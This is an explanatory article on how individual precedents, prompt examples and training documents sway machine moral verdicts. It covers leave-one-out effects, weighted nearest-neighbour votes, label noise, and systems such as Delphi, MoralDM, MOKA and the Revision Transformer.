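# How individual retrieved precedents, in-context examples and training documents sway machine moral judgements

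## What it means for one case to sway a machine's moral verdict

In machine moral judgement, a computer system judges whether an action described in words is right or wrong. The input might be "skipping a friend's wedding because of work". The output is a verdict, such as "wrong", "rude" or "acceptable", sometimes with a probability. Some systems do only this, but people also put such questions to general chatbots.

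All of these systems depend on judgements people have already made about other situations. A verdict usually depends on many of them at once, but sometimes a single one is enough to change it. Suppose a man missed his brother's wedding to work a shift at a warehouse, and someone judged this wrong. His case could affect a machine's answer about the friend's wedding at three points.

### Three routes for a single case

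A program can fetch the case from a case bank, a collection of described situations, each with a verdict or comment attached. To find cases that resemble the new one, the program turns every text into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that similar texts lie close together. The brother's wedding would lie near the friend's wedding, and a story about a late library book would lie far from both. A past case fetched with its verdict is called a precedent. Some systems decide the answer by a vote among the verdicts of the nearest precedents. Others, called retrieval-augmented models, pass the precedents to a language model along with the question.

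A language model is a program that continues text. Developers set its very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, by having it predict the next word across an enormous collection of documents. Given a question, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word and builds its answer from those probabilities. Everything in the prompt, including any case described there, affects these probabilities.

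A second route is to write the brother's wedding into the prompt as a worked question and answer. This is an in-context example, and prompting with several of them is called few-shot prompting. The model's parameters don't change, so the effect lasts only while the example is in the prompt, but it can still be large. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, tested GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on everyday situations that crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) had already judged. The model's verdicts were correct 60.2% of the time without examples and 82.8% of the time with worked examples in the prompt (the researchers tried three and thirty). GPT-3 is long out of date, and because the gain came from a set of examples, the result doesn't show how much any one of them contributed.

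The third route is training. If the story of the brother's wedding was among the model's training documents, it affected the model's parameters, and that effect remains even when the story is not in the input. The story may have been one page among billions in the first, general round of training. It may also have been part of fine-tuning, a shorter second round in which developers adjust the parameters on a small, chosen set of texts, such as a few thousand situations with verdicts.

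### The leave-one-out effect

One measure covers all three routes. The leave-one-out effect is the change in an output when one case or document is removed and everything else is kept. If φ stands for the quantity of interest, such as the probability of the verdict "wrong", then:

effect of case *i* = φ(all cases) − φ(all cases except *i*)

Suppose the machine gives "wrong" a probability of 0.70 with the brother's wedding case included and 0.40 without it. The effect is 0.30, and the verdict flips because the two probabilities are on either side of 0.5. A drop from 0.95 to 0.65 is just as large but leaves the verdict at "wrong". The size of the shift and the change of verdict are therefore separate results, and a study that reports only one omits important information.

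The idea comes from statistical work on outliers. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) reproduces a classic example, in which a set of points follows the line y = 2x except for one stray point at x = 5, y = 1.2. The standard method of fitting a line, which minimises the average squared error, produces a line that fits all of the points badly. One bad point can shift that line without limit. If the method minimises the median squared error instead, up to half of the data can be bad before the line becomes arbitrarily wrong. So the influence of one case depends on the rule that combines the cases as well as on the case itself.

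The effect is easy to measure for the first two routes, because the case is text outside the model and a researcher can delete it and ask again. Testing each of five precedents in a prompt takes five extra runs, or a few times that many if the model's answers vary from run to run. If the precedents come from a case bank, the researcher also has to choose where to delete the case. Deleting it from the prompt leaves one fewer precedent, while deleting it from the bank lets the next most similar case take its place.

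Measuring each of a prompt's *n* words or word fragments separately takes *n* runs, so a long prompt split into small pieces needs many. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) showed how to estimate all *n* effects together, using a number of runs that depends on the precision required and not on the prompt's length. They also proved that, in their formal setting, no method can do substantially better. The guarantee holds only if the model's output responds smoothly as pieces of the prompt are gradually faded out. They found behaviour consistent with this in Llama-3.2-1B, a small model.

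The results of deletion tests can also be used to train models. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) describes a procedure that measures whether an answer depended on a retrieved passage, a user's suggestion, a tool's output or another AI's answer. The researchers replace the model's own statement of what it relied on with one that matches the measurement, then fine-tune the model on the corrected version. For an input that influenced the answer, the new statement includes the words "I would not have given this answer without it", which describes the leave-one-out effect.

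The third route is much harder, because there is no text to delete. An exact answer requires retraining the model without the document, and even one retraining is not quite enough, because training involves random choices and two runs on identical data produce somewhat different models. The tests in *LoRIF* (2026) used GPT2-small, a very small language model by current standards, and a training set of only 1,024 passages. They removed 50 of those passages one at a time and repeated everything with 50 different random starting points to average out the noise. Including the full-data models used for comparison, this took 2,550 training runs.

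Retraining a large moral judgement system once for each judgement it learned from would take far too long. Delphi learned from 1.7 million judgements and took about 72 hours to train, according to Jiang and colleagues. One retraining for each judgement would take roughly 14,000 years on the same hardware. Researchers therefore use training-data attribution, a family of methods that *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes as attempts to predict the result of retraining without doing it. The best known is the influence function, which *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) brought to modern machine learning.

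An effect that is negligible on average can be large for one question. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that leaving one item out of a training set of millions will generally not change a model's overall behaviour much, but some items still matter more than others for a particular input. Delphi's results fit the claim about overall behaviour. It reached 86.9% accuracy with a thousandth of its training examples, and the rest added only about six points. The typical single judgement can hardly have moved the overall score, but that figure doesn't rule out a strong effect on a question that closely resembles it.

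The other feature is redundancy. If a collection holds ten near-copies of the brother's wedding, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, even if the ten together settle the verdict. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that related training cases often have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their individual effects, and *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) identifies redundancy as one factor that makes attribution methods perform worse. A small leave-one-out effect shows that the verdict does not depend on that particular copy, but the content of the case may still be important.

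### Who labelled the cases

Whether a case is used as a retrieved precedent, an in-context example or a training document, someone had to judge it first. Four collections of cases recur in this research, and their labels do not all mean the same thing.

"Am I the Asshole" (AITA) is a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict from their own lives and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other members vote by writing an abbreviation in a comment: YTA if the author is to blame, NTA if the other party is, ESH for everyone, NAH for no one, and INFO if the story leaves out too much. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020), in *Scruples*, collected 32,766 of these stories with 626,714 votes. A story's label is the option with the most votes, which can come from only a few people because the median story has eight votes. Lourie and colleagues found that many of the stories divide opinion. Because the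 label is the same whether the vote was eight to nothing or five to three, they recommend predicting the whole spread of votes.

The ETHICS dataset takes the opposite approach and excludes cases people disagree about. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, assembled more than 130,000 examples in five parts: justice, duty, virtue, well-being and commonsense morality. English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain supplied the data. For the commonsense part, crowdworkers wrote short first-person stories, and the researchers added longer ones from Reddit. Several workers then relabelled each example, and the researchers discarded examples with low agreement. They also avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing. A commonsense label records only whether the narrator clearly should not have done what they did. "I broke into a building"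 counts as wrong, although a firefighter might have good reason to. An action without that label is not clearly wrong, but it isn't necessarily good. Skipping a friend's wedding for work might well be excluded, because reasonable people disagree about it.

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) stores rules instead of verdicts on whole stories. Crowdworkers read 104,000 one-sentence situations, about 30,000 of them titles of AITA posts, and wrote one to five rules of thumb about each. A rule joins a judgement to an action, as in "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". The collection has 292,000 rules, with estimates of how many people would agree with them. Each label is one worker's statement of a social norm within the English-speaking cultures of North America. Rules for the same situation can conflict. For "punching a friend who stole from me", one rule is that injuring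 a person is unacceptable, and another is that it is OK to want revenge. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022) reports that many of the AITA situations have few rules, and that most of those have rules for one side only. A program that retrieves a single rule from this collection may therefore have had no opposing rule to find.

The largest of the four, the Commonsense Norm Bank, is mostly built out of the others. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, compiled its 1.7 million judgements to train Delphi. About 1.5 million come from Social Chemistry 101, and the rest come from ETHICS and two other collections, one of short moral stories and one of potentially offensive social media posts. The researchers also rewrote the original judgements to produce more of them. They turned a rule such as "it is kind to protect the feelings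 of others" into a statement to agree with and a reversed statement to reject, and they turned situations into questions. One crowdworker's opinion can therefore appear in the bank several times, which is the kind of redundancy that makes leave-one-out effects look small.

### Delphi and its critics

Delphi, released in 2021, was the best-known attempt to put such a collection inside a model. It was an 11-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on the Norm Bank. When someone typed in a situation, it generated a short phrase from whatever its parameters had retained of the 1.7 million judgements, without looking any up. Small changes in wording could alter the output. For example, "killing a bear" gave "it's wrong", "killing a bear to save a child" gave "it's okay", and "killing a bear to please a child" gave "it's wrong" again. On situations held back from training, Delphi matched the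 crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time. The public sent its online demonstration more than four million queries.

Within weeks, Talat, Blix and colleagues objected to the whole project in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), an argument they developed in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022). They start from the point that a model that learns perfectly from its labels can at best reproduce the opinions its annotators held when they supplied them. Where the source datasets describe their annotators, these were overwhelmingly white and American, and much of the material came from Reddit. Some labels are not about morality. For example, Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "it's bad", which is sensible medical advice rather than a moral judgement.

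A broader sample of people would not answer the objection. When a crowd guesses an ox's weight, the average lands near the truth because the ox has a true weight. Talat and colleagues call it a "category error" to treat morality the same way. They give the example of prejudice against Roma people, which majorities hold in some parts of Europe. A model that learned from a perfectly representative sample there could output that prejudice as a moral verdict.

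Jiang and colleagues agree with much of this. They describe the Norm Bank as the judgements of particular participants, most of them educated, white and American, and they do not vouch for its correctness. They say they designed Delphi to predict people's judgements, not to state a "moral truth". Talat and colleagues reply that this distinction disappears in use, because outputting "it's wrong" amounts to telling somebody what not to do, whatever the system's builders intended. This seems right from the user's side, since the answer comes with no note about who was polled. One remedy Jiang and colleagues tried was adding more cases. They took about 78,000 queries from the public demonstration, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and had crowdworkers correct the answers. After retraining, the share of human-rights statements that the system got wrong fell from 1.3% to 0.7%.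 This improved the output, but the new labels are again crowdworkers' opinions, so the objection still applies.

The objection also limits what "an unrepresentative case" can mean. A case is unrepresentative if its verdict differs from the verdicts in most comparable cases, or from the verdict most judges would give it. The term therefore measures distance from prevailing opinion. In a collection full of anti-Roma judgements, for example, a case with a fair verdict would be unrepresentative.

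## How a vote among the nearest labelled cases produces a verdict

The simplest way to use a case bank is to find the stored cases most like the new one and return the verdict most of them have. This method, called the nearest-neighbour rule, is more than fifty years old and still in use. The calculation is short, so it is easy to see exactly how much one precedent contributes to a verdict.

### The rule and its weights

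A program that applies the rule to "skipping a friend's wedding because of work" goes through four steps:

1. It turns the sentence into an embedding, using the same embedding model as for the stored cases.
2. It computes how similar this embedding is to each stored one. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when they have nothing in common.
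3. It ranks the stored cases by similarity and keeps the top *k*.
4. It counts their verdicts.

In the plain version each of the *k* cases has one vote:

share for "wrong" = (number of the *k* nearest cases labelled "wrong") / *k*

The program answers "wrong" if this share is above one half. In the weighted version, closer cases count for more:

share for "wrong" = (sum of *w*ᵢ over the nearest cases labelled "wrong") / (sum of *w*ᵢ over all *k* nearest cases)

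where *w*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ / τ)

Here *s*ᵢ is the similarity of case *i*, and τ is the temperature, which the designer picks. A lower τ makes the weights fall faster as similarity drops. *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance-level Discrimination* (2018), a paper on image recognition, used this formula with τ = 0.07 and *k* = 200. Other choices are also common. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (2026) tries equal weights, exponential weights and weights equal to one divided by the distance, with *k* between 5 and 25.

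Suppose the five nearest precedents for the friend's wedding are these (the cases and numbers are invented):

| Precedent | Similarity | Verdict | Weight at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing a brother's wedding to work a shift | 0.95 | wrong | 13,360 |
| Missing a friend's birthday dinner because of a deadline | 0.60 | acceptable | 403 |
| Leaving a cousin's party early for a night shift | 0.58 | acceptable | 330 |
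| Declining a colleague's wedding invitation | 0.55 | acceptable | 245 |
| Working through a family holiday | 0.52 | acceptable | 181 |

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.90 between moral dilemmas and neutrally worded versions of them, and 0.27 between randomly paired dilemmas. The brother's wedding is therefore about as close as a rewording would be, and the other four are loosely related.

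With *k* = 1, the verdict is "wrong". With an equal vote among the five nearest cases, it is "acceptable", by 4 to 1. With the exponential weights, it is "wrong" again, because the brother's wedding has 13,360 of the total weight of 14,519, or 92%. At τ = 0.07, its share would be 98%. The verdict changes back to "acceptable" once τ rises above about 0.28. Weights of one divided by the distance also give "acceptable", with 42% of the weight for "wrong". The precedents are the same every time, so the verdict depends on which rule the designer chooses.

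Only one of the five cases is labelled "wrong", so its share of the vote is also its leave-one-out effect, provided that its replacement is labelled "acceptable". The effect is 1.00 with *k* = 1, 0.20 with the equal vote and 0.92 with the exponential weights. In an equal vote, one case can never move the share by more than 1/*k*, so it changes the verdict only when the rest of the vote is close. Exponential weights have no such limit. A designer may want the brother's wedding to count most, since it is by far the closest precedent, but then loses most of the vote's protection against bad labels.

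### Wrong labels and divided opinion

Suppose that 10% of the labels in the bank are wrong, in the sense that most judges would give a different verdict, and that the five nearest cases all deserve the same one. With *k* = 1, the program errs whenever its one neighbour has a wrong label, which is 10% of the time. A majority of five errs only if at least three of the labels are wrong at once. If the errors are independent, the probability is:

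10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

That error rate is about 0.9%. The weighted vote in the wedding example gets none of this benefit, because one case holds 92% of the weight. The verdict always follows that case's label, so the error rate is 10% again.

Gao, Yang and Zhou (2016) proved in *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor To Random Noisy Labels* that if random errors are equally likely in both directions, the vote's error rate approaches the lowest possible one as the bank grows, as long as *k* also grows, but more slowly. The single-neighbour rule never reaches that minimum. Even when the correct labels are perfectly predictable, its error rate settles at the rate of wrong labels.

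Voting helps less if the errors lean one way. Suppose labellers mark 30% of acceptable acts as "wrong" and never make the opposite mistake. If 40% of cases of a certain kind should be labelled "wrong", the bank will have that label on 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 58% of them. Consulting more neighbours then makes the program more likely to return "wrong", even though most of these cases are acceptable.

On divisive questions, a label can be an honest opinion and still be a poor predictor of other people's opinions. Suppose 80% of people think skipping the wedding is wrong, and each stored label comes from one person. A program that always answers "wrong" will disagree with a randomly chosen person 20% of the time, and no program can do better. A program that copies one neighbour's label will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), and a majority vote of five neighbours lowers this to about 23%.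 Cover and Hart (1967) analysed the single-neighbour rule in general in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*. Cover (1982), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, summarised their result as an error rate at most twice the minimum, so that "half the classification information" in an infinitely large collection lies in the nearest neighbour. This is impressive for one case, but the error rate can still be high when the minimum is high, as it is for many of the AITA stories.

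### Cases that are wrong together

The 0.9% figure assumes that the five labels are independent, and near-duplicates break that assumption. If three of the five nearest cases are rewordings of one crowdworker's judgement, they are right or wrong together and form a majority by themselves, so the error rate returns to 10%. With two rewordings and three independent cases, it is about 2.8%.

Real case banks contain many such families. The Commonsense Norm Bank includes reworded judgements, and Talat and colleagues point out that its collection of short moral stories was built on Social Chemistry 101. Forbes and colleagues often collected more than one rule for a situation in that dataset, so several of the five nearest precedents may go back to a single Reddit post. The vote then looks like a consensus of five when it reflects one person's story and perhaps one or two workers' reactions to it.

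Errors can also cluster without copying. Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018), in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, give the example of an annotator who labels every poodle as a cat. They changed 20% of the labels in a set of handwritten digits and trained a neural network on them. The network still classified nearly 100% of new digits correctly when the changed labels were scattered at random, but only about 80% when they fell on groups of similar images. The nearest-neighbour rule explains the difference. Scattered errors rarely form a majority among any image's neighbours, but inside a mislabelled group nearly all the neighbours are wrong, and counting more of them doesn't help until the count includes images outside the group.

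The equivalent in a moral case bank would be one worker who happened to label most of the wedding cases and who believes that work excuses any absence. The digit experiment suggests that such a cluster of labels could also matter when the cases are training documents, because the network's output resembled a vote among the training examples closest to the new one. But this evidence comes from image classifiers, and language models may behave differently.

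### What "similar" should mean

Two texts can share nearly all their content, and so have very similar embeddings, but still differ morally. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) made pairs of this kind by changing a few letters or words. On average, their participants rated a person who cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him" at −2.94, clearly immoral, and one who does it "to shave him" at +0.48. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, gave −3.90 and −3.82. The study did not test retrieval, but a nearest-neighbour program would face the same problem. If its bank held the first sentence, it would very likely retrieve it as the closest precedent for the second.

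In an early test of the rule on moral material, accuracy depended heavily on the embedding. *Contextualized moral inference* (Xie, Hirst and Xu, 2020) used a vote of five neighbours to sort short descriptions of behaviour into moral categories such as loyalty and honesty, a harder task than telling right from wrong. On the largest set, of 500 descriptions, the vote was correct 46.2% of the time with embeddings of whole sentences and 14.0% with averages of single-word embeddings, compared with 10% for guessing. Replacing the vote with other standard classifiers changed the 46.2% figure by only a few points. Single words still caused errors with sentence embeddings. One classifier that used them put a man who "cheats his family" out of money under fairness, where the human label was loyalty. On the smallest set, of 69 descriptions, the vote did slightly better with an embedding of the main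 verb alone (41.4%) than with one of the whole sentence (38.2%). Embedding models have improved a great deal since 2020, but training them still requires some definition of similarity.

One option is to train the embeddings on moral labels. Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah (2024), in *Morality is Non-Binary*, did this with about 35,000 tweets that annotators had marked for values and violations such as care, harm, fairness and cheating. Retraining an embedding model on the tweets without the labels produced no visible moral groups. With the labels, tweets about care had an average similarity of 0.81 to each other and 0.05 to tweets about cheating. This training makes neighbours morally alike, at least in the annotators' judgement. Human labels then affect the verdict twice, because they determine which precedents the program retrieves and also supply those precedents' votes.

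*Morality is Contextual* (2025) groups scenarios that people judge similarly, then uses a language model to identify the features that the scenarios in each group share. Two scenarios about stealing could be in different groups if people judge them differently.

Another option is to compare how the parts of two stories relate to each other. *ARN* (2023), a test of analogical reasoning, distinguishes surface mappings, in which two stories have similar characters or actions, from system mappings, in which the whole pattern of relations corresponds. Stories that illustrate the same proverb have a system mapping even if one is about farmers and the other about bankers. *StoryAnalogy* (2023) found ordinary embeddings suitable for retrieving literally similar stories but not analogous ones. Researchers are still working on this problem, including in *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), a competition to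 build embeddings that place a story closer to whichever of two candidates people consider more similar as a narrative.

### MoralDM: comparing the structure of dilemmas

*An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) describes MoralDM, a moral decision program built at Northwestern University that compares cases by structural similarity. It uses logical descriptions instead of embeddings. A language program, with some human help, turns a dilemma written in simplified English into statements about who does what and what that causes. The Structure-Mapping Engine then lines up two descriptions and scores how well their relations correspond. It gives preference to relations that contain other relations, such as an action causing one outcome that prevents another.

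MoralDM can connect dilemmas with very different content. In one, you can send a food convoy to a second refugee camp, which saves 1,000 people there but lets 100 die in the first camp. In another, you can move road safety funds to a new area, which saves 200 lives a year there but costs 50 in the old one. The two descriptions share few words, but in both dilemmas an intervention saves more people at the expense of those who already had the help. MoralDM had decided against moving the funds, and it used that case as a precedent for leaving the convoy alone, which most people also chose.

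MoralDM uses a form of nearest-neighbour vote. It compares the new dilemma with every solved one and drops those whose similarity score is below a threshold, as well as those in which the relative size of the two outcomes differs from that in the new dilemma. It then picks the option that most of the remaining precedents support, and breaks ties by average similarity. A second module applies fixed rules, for instance that certain values must not be traded away. If the two modules disagree, MoralDM follows the rules rather than the precedents.

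Dehghani and colleagues counted a decision as correct if it matched what participants chose in the psychology studies that the dilemmas came from. In one experiment, MoralDM got all eight dilemmas right, although its precedents gave no correct answer in three of them, once because no cases had been stored yet. In another experiment, it got eleven of twelve dilemmas right, the same score as with precedents alone, compared with eight for rules alone. The researchers then tested the precedents alone with every possible set of one to seven stored cases. With more cases, the program gave more correct answers and failed to answer less often. The share of wrong answers rose from 18% to 25%, but the change was not statistically significant.

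Comparing a new dilemma with every stored case takes too long in a large case bank, and it doesn't solve the problem of nearly identical cases with opposite verdicts. Blass and Forbus (2015), in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, worked on both problems. In one of their pairs of dilemmas, a bomb is about to kill nine people in a restaurant. Most people accept throwing the bomb onto the patio, where it will kill one person, but most reject throwing one person onto the bomb, although the numbers are the same. The usual explanation is the principle of double effect, which permits harm as a side effect of preventing a greater harm but forbids using harm as the means. A program that retrieves by surface similarity will tend to pick each dilemma as the precedent for the other and get both wrong.

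Blass and Forbus added a two-stage retrieval method called MAC/FAC. The first stage makes a quick, rough comparison of contents across the whole bank and keeps at most three candidates. The second runs the slower structural match on those candidates only. The program then checks whether the best match implies anything that contradicts its information about the new dilemma. If so, it rejects the match and tries the next one. It takes its decision from the first match that passes this check, so the verdict comes from a single precedent rather than a vote.

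They also let the program merge similar cases into generalisations. A merged case records how often each fact occurred in its members, and the program ignores facts below a cut-off. Details like bombs and trolleys fade as more cases join, while the shared pattern of causes remains. Blass and Forbus compared four conditions on eight dilemmas, arranged in four confusable pairs, with every possible bank drawn from the other seven:

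| What the program searched | Result |
|---|---|
| All cases, with a full structural match | All eight correct with seven stored cases |
| Generalisations only, with MAC/FAC | Identical to the full match |
| Generalisations and single cases, with MAC/FAC | All eight correct with seven stored cases, but less accurate than generalisations only across banks of five to seven |
| Single cases only, with MAC/FAC | Not all correct even with seven stored cases, and less accurate than generalisations only across banks of five to seven |

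The program had to search the bank a second time in 35% of trials when it used only single cases, and in 25% when it used generalisations. This supports the idea that a precedent's incidental details cause bad matches, and that merging cases reduces this problem.

The perfect scores, however, mean only that the program always found an answer, because the consistency check ruled out wrong ones. The original MoralDM, which could give wrong answers, reached at most 75% on the same dilemmas when it relied on precedents. All eight dilemmas also depend on the same principle, and hand-written rules had already classified each harm as a means or a side effect. Each stored case came with a justification as well as a verdict. A typical AITA post has none of this, so someone would have to extract it before the method could start.

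### MOKA: retrieved verdicts as reading matter

More recent systems usually go back to embeddings and use a language model to interpret the precedents. One of these, *MOKA* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), analyses news. Given a sentence and its context, it picks out morally significant events, identifies who acted and who was affected, and names the value involved, such as care or betrayal. It is based on Flan-T5-large, a language model with about 770 million parameters, which is very small by today's standards.

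Zhang and colleagues made seven banks of labelled scenarios from the Norm Bank, ETHICS and Social Chemistry 101. The largest has 400,000 scenarios with the labels "morally good", "morally wrong" and "amoral". Three others contain the same 122,906 scenarios with different kinds of label. MOKA uses one bank at a time, because combining them brought no improvement. It retrieves the three scenarios closest to the news passage and adds them, with their labels, to the model's input. There is no count of votes. (The Revision Transformer, a related system, shows a language model stored verdicts in a similar way.)

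The scenarios helped a little on most measures. Plain Flan-T5 scored 53.8 at naming the value in an event on F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed and false answers. The versions with scenarios scored between 54.7 and 57.5, depending on the bank. Scores for finding the word that marks the event were 46.2 without scenarios and between 46.1 and 47.6 with them. The largest gain was in naming the broad type of value in a separate set of news articles, where the score rose from 25.4 to between 30.0 and 32.5. It is unclear how much of these gains came from retrieval, because the versions with scenarios had also gone through extra training on the same bank, and no reported version had that training without retrieval.

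The model might also have copied the retrieved labels instead of working out its own answer. During the extra training, it had to label a scenario while seeing three similar scenarios with their labels, so copying would often have given the right answer. To discourage this, Zhang and colleagues hid one of the three labels at random and trained the model to fill it in. When the task was to name the value in an event, hiding labels improved the score with three of the seven banks and lowered it with the other four.

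The final task, naming the value an event shows, such as care or betrayal, offers better evidence against simple copying. Among the versions that used only scenarios, the best score, 57.5, came with the bank whose labels are "morally good", "morally wrong" and "amoral". None of these labels is a valid answer in this task, so the model must have used the bank less directly. A bank with labels it could have copied word for word scored lower, at 56.3. Zhang and colleagues did not remove retrieved scenarios one at a time, so the effect of removing a single precedent from MOKA is unknown.

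## Showing a language model the closest stored verdict

The Revision Transformer is easier to analyse than MOKA because in its experiments the language model received at most one stored verdict at a time. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Revision Transformers* as an alternative to retraining. Moral views differ between people and change over time, and hardly anyone can afford to retrain a large model like Delphi whenever they disagree with it. The language model's parameters never change. Instead, the user writes corrections into a case bank, and can edit or delete entries or swap in a different bank.

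### One entry or none

To answer a question, the program goes through these steps:

1. It turns the question and every entry in the bank into embeddings.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between the question and each entry, and keeps the entries that score above a threshold, *t*.
3. If more than *c* entries pass, it keeps only the *c* most similar.
4. If none pass, it asks the user for a verdict and adds this to the bank.
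5. It puts the entries it kept in front of the question, and the language model answers.
6. If the user thinks the answer is wrong, the user can correct the bank.

Friedrich and colleagues set *t* to 0.875 and *c* to 1, so the language model saw the new question either alone or with one stored question and its answer. The precedent is therefore also an in-context example, selected separately for each new question.

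The nearest-neighbour rule with *k* = 1 also depends on a single case, but it always returns the closest case's label, however distant that case is. Here the threshold excludes distant cases, and the language model can in principle give a different verdict from the precedent's.

The threshold also affects what happens when someone deletes a case. In the invented wedding example, the brother's wedding had a similarity of 0.95 and the next case, a missed birthday dinner, had 0.60. With *t* = 0.875, deleting the brother's wedding leaves no precedent, so the verdict depends on the language model's parameters alone. With *t* = 0.5, the birthday dinner replaces it, and the model receives the verdict "acceptable" instead of "wrong".

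### Results on the Norm Bank

Friedrich and colleagues tested the system on the yes-or-no part of the Norm Bank, which contains the pairs of opposite statements that Jiang and colleagues made from rules. For example, "It's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend" has the answer "Yes, it's ok". The same statement with "wrong" in place of "okay" has the answer "No, it's ok". This part has 398,468 items for training, 39,606 for validation (checking choices about the method) and 39,440 for the final test. Friedrich and colleagues used the training items as entries in the system's bank, in place of corrections from real users, and did not train the language model on any of the items.

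Their main language model was T0, from 2021, and they also tried two versions of Bloom, another old model. Accuracy here is the share of test answers on the same side as the label, positive or negative.

| Language model | Entries in the bank | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | none | 63% |
| T0 | 398,468 | 86% |
| T0 | 29,825 | 86% |
| T0 | 32,912 | 91% |
| Bloom, 3 billion parameters | none | 67% |
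| Bloom, 3 billion parameters | 398,468 | 82% |
| Bloom, 176 billion parameters | none | 71% |
| Bloom, 176 billion parameters | 398,468 | 90% |

Access to the full bank raised T0's accuracy by 23 points. The small Bloom model with the bank also beat the large one without it, although the large one has almost sixty times as many parameters.

Friedrich and colleagues got the bank of 29,825 entries by keeping only the training items that helped the system answer validation questions correctly. This removed more than 92% of the original entries, but accuracy stayed at 86%, so most of them were unnecessary for the overall score. A random cut of the same size might have reduced accuracy, since this one kept entries that had already proved useful.

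For a single question, however, only the stored verdict shown to the model can affect the answer. If that verdict is missing or wrong, a smaller bank is less likely to contain a close substitute.

The rise to 91% is harder to interpret because the added entries were chosen to match the test questions. With the smaller bank, about 5,000 of the roughly 40,000 test questions had no entry above the threshold. To simulate a user who fills such gaps, Friedrich and colleagues searched the validation items for close matches, found them for about 3,000 of these questions, and added about as many entries to the bank. They then measured accuracy on the same test questions, so the 91% applies to a user who fills gaps and asks again. The gain on new questions could be smaller.

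The 3,000 new matches are also too few to explain the whole gain, unless those questions were unusually hard for T0. If T0 had been answering 63% of them correctly, it was getting about 1,110 wrong, and correcting all of those would account for less than 3 of the 5 percentage points gained. Some of the gain may have come from new entries replacing worse precedents for questions that already had one.

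### Where to set the threshold

Overall accuracy combines the results for two groups of questions:

overall accuracy = *m* × (accuracy with a precedent) + (1 − *m*) × (accuracy without one)

Here *m* is the share of questions with at least one entry above the threshold, which was about seven in eight with the smaller bank. If T0 was right 63% of the time on the rest, the overall accuracy of 86% implies about 89% on questions with a precedent.

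Accuracy rose as Friedrich and colleagues counted only questions whose precedent had a similarity of at least 0.80, then 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. Similarity may not explain all of this rise, because common topics tend to have more close matches and may also be easier.

Raising *t* therefore makes the precedents more relevant, but fewer questions get one. As *t* approaches 1, the program finds almost nothing, and overall accuracy falls back to that of T0 alone. If *t* is too low, nearly every question gets a precedent, but some are irrelevant. A high threshold also makes more work for the user, because the program asks for a verdict every time it finds nothing.

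A similarity threshold that works well for one embedding model may be useless for another. In one of Friedrich and colleagues' examples, the stored statement "Aircrafts pollute the environment" had a similarity of 0.94 to a question about whether aircraft pollute and 0.69 to one about the fastest way to travel to New York. With the embeddings used for the dilemma comparison in the previous section, random pairs had an average similarity of only 0.27. A threshold of 0.6 would exclude most unrelated pairs with those embeddings, but it would retrieve the aircraft statement for the New York question.

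T0 ignored the pollution entry in that example and answered that flying was fastest. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the language model can act as a second filter against irrelevant precedents. The example is easy, though, because a statement about pollution can't answer a question about speed. A better test would use a precedent that closely resembles the question but differs morally, as with the sentences about cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" and "to shave him".

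When no stored entry is close enough to a question, the program abstains, meaning that it asks the user instead of giving a verdict. (For the scores above, T0 answered these questions anyway.) The program abstains because the bank has a gap, even if the verdict isn't in doubt. Friedrich and colleagues use "Should I kill people?" as an example of a question that a language model can already answer acceptably without a bank. A more serious problem arises when the bank contains one crowdworker's opinion on a divisive question, because the program will show it to the model without any warning. To detect the disagreement, the program would need several entries on the same question or a record of how many people agreed with each one.

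### Copied labels and inverted entries

T0 may have improved because it worked out what each precedent implied for the new question, or because it repeated the stored answer. Friedrich and colleagues could have checked this by comparing T0 with a program that returns the closest entry's label without using a language model, but they report no such comparison. The link between similarity and accuracy doesn't show which explanation is right, because a program that copied labels would also do better with closer entries.

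The paired statements would make a good test. The two statements about turning down trips differ by one word, so their embeddings are probably very close, but their answers are opposite. If one is in the bank and a user asks about the other, copying the stored verdict gives the wrong answer, but a model that takes the wording into account can still get it right.

The Bloom results provide some indirect evidence. A program that copied the precedent's verdict would score the same on questions with a precedent, whichever language model it was paired with. The two Bloom models scored 82% and 90% with the same bank. Without a bank they differed by four points, but at most about an eighth of the questions lacked a precedent, so that difference explains at most about half a point of the eight-point gap. The choice of language model therefore mattered even when there was a precedent. The larger model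 may have interpreted the precedents better, or it may have repeated them more reliably.

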